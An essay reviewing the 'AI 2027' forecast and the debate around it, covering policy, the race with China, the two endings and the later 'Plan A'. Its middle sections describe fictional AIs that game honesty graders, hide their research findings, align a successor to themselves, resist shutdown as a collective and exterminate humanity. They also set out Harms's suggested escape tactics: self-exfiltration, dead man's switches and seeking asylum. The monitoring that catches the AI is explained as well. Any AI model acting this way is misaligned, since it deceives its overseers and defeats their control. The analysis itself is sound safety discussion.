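Anders Lindström could not accept that news of the new models would spread only slowly through the American government, and thought it more plausible that the government would know about every step and drive the project. Another commenter answered that large institutions usually lag years behind new technology, and that the United States took large-scale action on Covid only after cases had been growing exponentially for some time. The commenter added that "the government" is many people, some of whom can know things that the institution does not act on. The reply was that governments had moved fast to build the atomic bomb and reach the Moon, and that it seemed odd to assume that the state directs AI in China while a group of "quirky nerds" controls billions of dollars' worth of compute in America.

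Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also noticed in his newsletter, *Import AI*, that governments in the scenario mostly build infrastructure for the companies, add security and eventually negotiate treaties. He thought this made sense and found it deeply worrying.

So far Washington has become involved earlier than in the scenario, where the Oversight Committee is formed only in October 2027. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Federal Trade Commission has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Lindström was right to expect an attentive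 government, but the companies still decide what to build and their commitments are voluntary, which is closer to the scenario than to a state project.

### A story about competition with China

Vice President Vance seems to have taken the scenario as a warning about China. The critique reposted as *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* complained that people generally read the scenario this way, when the authors meant to warn about unsafe AI. It cited Vance's interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, in which he worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to AI under Chinese control. The critic wrote that if the authors had hoped to make someone like Vance take a pause seriously, they had failed completely.

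The LessWrong user who reposted the critique replied that China refuses to pause in both endings and gets a misaligned AI each time, while America must slow down to get an AI that follows orders.

This is a correct account of the plot, but the complaint was about what readers took from it. Readers could also easily come to Vance's reading from the plot, because DeepCent is so close behind that the committee faces much the same problem he raised. Alexander later addressed this problem in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he wrote that most people who discuss a complete pause want China to stop too. He estimated that the more modest safety measures under discussion would set America back perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in the race, compared with its tenfold advantage in compute.

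Less than a day after the launch, the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan gave some of the first Chinese readers a summary of the timeline that left out everything about China.

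## The AI's goals and the two endings

In the scenario, beating China does America no good if OpenBrain's AI has goals of its own. The company trains its models on the Spec, a written set of goals and principles that includes honesty and harmlessness. "AI 2027" explains in some detail why that training would fail. It also warns that researchers disagree about what goals such systems would develop, and says it uses one hypothesis to keep the story concrete.

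### How Agent-4 gets its goals

A model first picks up human concepts, including moral ones, by learning to predict text written by all kinds of people. OpenBrain then trains it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and in the story this works. Problems start when the company trains the model to finish long, difficult tasks by rewarding success. The model can score better if it loosens its idea of honesty a little, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. The graders can check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, and in all others they reward whatever looks honest.

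Training also turns means into ends. An assistant might at first gather information or flatter people because this helps it do its job. Reasoning about why it helps every time takes computation and sometimes interferes with the work, so training gradually removes the reasoning and keeps the habit. The model then seeks information, resources and approval for their own sake.

Agent-3 reaches this state but does not plot against anyone. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets much more training, graded by Agent-3 and other copies of Agent-4. Agent-3 cannot follow Agent-4's thinking, which consists of long strings of numbers instead of words. Training leaves Agent-4 with the goals of writing code that works, advancing AI research, and gaining knowledge and influence. A single copy does not mind being switched off, since this happens constantly in ordinary research. But the copies as a group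 try to survive and expand, for much the same reasons companies do. The copies care about people's wishes roughly as much as most people care about insects' wishes.

Agent-4 then has to make a more capable successor share its goals, which OpenBrain failed to do. It has 300,000 fast-thinking copies of itself for the task, while OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers, who work on giving AI the goals its developers intend. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 cannot tell which of its conflicting drives are its real goals, so it postpones the question and builds Agent-5 around a single aim, making the world safe for Agent-4. It does most of this work openly, because aligning Agent-5 to Agent-4 takes nearly the same research as aligning it to the Spec.

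Max Harms, the MIRI researcher who wrote *Thoughts on AI 2027*, recognised this as a version of corrigibility, an approach in which an AI supports its overseers and accepts their corrections without having to share all their values. He wondered why the humans in the story had not put more effort into the same approach.

### Whether the AI would kill everyone

The LessWrong user uugr asked what is supposed to happen to the human values that a model absorbs in training. uugr also saw a tension in the race ending between the AI killing humans and wanting human-like creatures. In 2030 Consensus-1, the joint successor to Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI, kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Later, bioengineered human-like creatures, "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in offices all day and excitedly approve of everything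 the AI does.

Kokotajlo replied that the authors were very uncertain about this and thought it quite plausible that the AI would keep most people alive.

"AI 2027" partly answers uugr's first question in its account of training. A model can understand what people mean by "virtuous" without caring about virtue, and training rewarded Agent-4 for winning approval, whether or not people were better off. Creatures bred to approve of everything would satisfy a drive for approval more reliably than real people, who might object.

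This explains why the AI would make the creatures, but not why it would kill humanity, for which the story gives a fairly weak reason. "AI 2027" notes in a footnote that the AI could preserve the Earth if it cared to and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead. With the whole solar system available, the AI would give up very little by sparing humanity, so even a faint remnant of human values might be enough to make it do so. The robots also scan their victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival, so "AI 2027" jokes that "arguably" only a few people really died.

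Harms also thought that a superintelligence would not need to release a bioweapon, and expected it to domesticate people even more thoroughly than the corgi comparison suggests, or to get rid of them by ordinary means where necessary. In all these versions, people permanently lose control of their future. Kokotajlo's reply makes extinction a less certain part of the forecast than the race ending suggests.

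### Why Agent-4 lets itself be caught

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain catches Agent-4 by cutting its copies off from one another. Once the company locks their shared memory, half a million copies have to message each other in English on Slack. Weaker models read all of the messages, and the researchers use the lies they find to train a lie detector. They also isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same questions about its research. Every version says the work is too complicated for humans. But the isolated versions cannot agree on a story in advance, so they contradict each other when the researchers ask for details. It turns out that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal workings and has hidden this so that it could align its successor to itself.

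Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written on LessWrong, asked why Agent-4 would let itself be locked out like this. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and it knows that the company is suspicious. "AI 2027" describes it as probably able to break into the servers it runs on and control some of what the human staff see.

Kokotajlo defended the plot but said the objection might count against the slowdown ending in particular. The scenario gives Agent-4 a reason to be patient. As long as it appears aligned, OpenBrain will trust it with more and more and eventually let it design Agent-5, so a dramatic escape would risk a winning position. This patience pays off in the race ending but gets Agent-4 shut down in the slowdown ending. Only two votes on a committee of ten separate these outcomes, and an AI unsure of those votes would have good reason to prepare for losing them.

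Harms made the same criticism more bluntly. *AI 2027* asks why Agent-4 would try to escape its data centre, and Harms answered, "This scenario is why!" Agent-4 would have read the scenario and seen how easily a committee could switch it off. Harms expected it to get copies of itself out and set up dead man's switches that would take effect if someone shut it down. If a scandal did bring it down, it could campaign for legal personhood, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might gladly host it in return for its help.

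### Why there are two endings

The authors wrote the race ending first. According to *AI 2027*, they were not aiming for any particular conclusion, and they added the slowdown ending, which took several attempts, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts and would notice a plot. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. By January 2028 the researchers have Safer-2, which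 is aligned, and in April they have a superintelligence, Safer-4. In July Safer-4 makes a secret bargain with China's misaligned AI over who gets which parts of space, and reports the whole conversation to the White House.

The moderator complained that offering two endings works as a rhetorical device. This had some merit, since one ending leads to death and the other to flying cars. The authors denied intending this, and the moderator believed them. Another complaint was that the slowdown ending flatters alignment researchers. In that ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside experts, who expose Agent-4, and the enlarged team has an aligned AI about three months after the committee's vote. The authors said in an appendix that AIs do most of the intellectual work and that the ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions. Even so, the people who save the world in this ending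 resemble the story's readers on LessWrong.

Mitchell_Porter objected that humans would not stay in charge of a superintelligence. The slowdown ending gives this objection some support. By April 2028, OpenBrain's technical staff are staring at screens while AIs tutor them, and some beg for more time because AIs wrote most of the safety tests. By June, AIs are steering the negotiations between America and China. People remain in charge only because Safer-4 actually wants to obey them, and if the researchers have made a mistake, they can't find out until it is too late.

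Even if Safer-4 is obedient, it obeys a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. According to an appendix, they could plausibly either give up this power eventually or use it to end democracy. They could probably keep it indefinitely if they wanted to. Alexander later summed up the two endings as "oligarchy or extinction".

Harms considered the race "the only realistic path presented" and thought the slowdown contained "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Harms argued that if either country went back to weaker models, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, opponents of the pause would take the models to other countries and continue there. Harms also doubted that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment as seriously as they do in the slowdown, since leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight instead of the fundamentally different kind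 of mind they needed.

Harms also had a technical worry about how OpenBrain gets to Safer-2. The company trains many models, reads their thoughts and changes the training whenever it finds bad ones. Selecting this hard for models that seem safe can produce models that are better at seeming safe.

The authors agreed with much of this. They called the slowdown ending their best guess at how humanity might "successfully muddle through" with luck and with virtuous people winning power struggles, but they did not think anyone should aim for it. They included it partly because Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be aiming for something similar, and they challenged the companies to write ten-page scenarios of their own.

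### The call for outside review

A commenter who worked in climate science raised the effect of such stories on readers' mental health. The commenter said that respectable groups in that field had also published disaster scenarios, but generally after much more review. The commenter suggested that authors should have to persuade a sample of experts, including critics of short timelines, to vouch for a work's rigour before publishing it for a wide audience. Alternatively, experts could publish their comments alongside it.

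Kokotajlo sympathised but said his first priority was to work out what the future might look like and communicate it clearly. He did not see how approval from sceptics would comfort anyone, since it would make the scenario harder to dismiss. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of short timelines, had read a draft and liked it, as had the policy writer Dean W. Ball. Kokotajlo liked the idea of publishing critiques alongside future work, and hoped the slowdown ending had helped readers who would otherwise have seen only the race ending.

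He was probably right that endorsements would not have calmed frightened readers. The case for review as quality control is better, since the bug in the timelines models' code and Peter Johnson's criticisms of the models became known only after publication.

### The ending the authors would recommend

A reader, Knight Lee, asked for a good ending that the authors would recommend, and Thomas Larsen replied with a five-step outline. In it, both leading AI projects stop, a treaty pauses further development, and solving alignment then takes one to 20 years. The authors could not make this ending feel realistic.

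Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by America and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving people free to use today's AI.

The AI Futures Project gave its own answer in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, which presents "Plan A", described by the group as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its six authors include Larsen, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued about tariffs and algorithms under the original post. In the new story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not agreed to delay it.

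Alexander explained how in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Neither country trusts the other, so the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both sides can inspect. *Introducing Plan A* gives an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress with them.

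That sets a rough deadline for the delay. The treaty might also collapse, or chips and algorithms might improve until anyone could train a dangerous AI on a few hidden machines. So the two countries together keep raising the permitted level of AI until the mid-2030s, when they pause at about the level of the greatest human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and have them work on alignment. Safety at this stage depends mainly on the AIs being unable to escape, even if their goals are wrong.

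Plan A avoids the problem that had stopped Larsen's outline by assuming that America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves as they plausibly would. The Japanese company Timewell (2026) reports that the plan's authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even if the audience would probably not listen.

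The plan also agrees in part with Mitchell_Porter, since humans do not keep complete control even in the future it recommends. Around 2040, once everyone is very sure that the AIs are aligned, people give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons but continue to make ordinary policy themselves. One of its authors admitted, in a discussion of *AI 2040*, that making AIs philosophically competent enough for the handover "may be very difficult and not happen by default".

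Some readers wanted a stricter halt to AI development. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement argued that controlling giant data centres would not be enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research, much as they restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons. An author answered that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to them if there were political will for them. The same author said that Plan S, a longer pause sketched in the same document, "might even be better than Plan A". Another reader pointed out that if such an algorithm were kept secret and only the American and Chinese governments knew of it, each could run it without the other finding out.

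By then, AI companies' staff and leaders were also asking for a slowdown, though a much less drastic one. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

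In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" Leaders of real AI companies have been more willing to slow down, at least in public and if the rules also bind their competitors. But a wait of 60 to 90 days would last about as long as OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent when the committee votes. If China did not also wait, a company in OpenBrain's position could lose its whole lead in one pause, and the White House would face the same choice as the committee.
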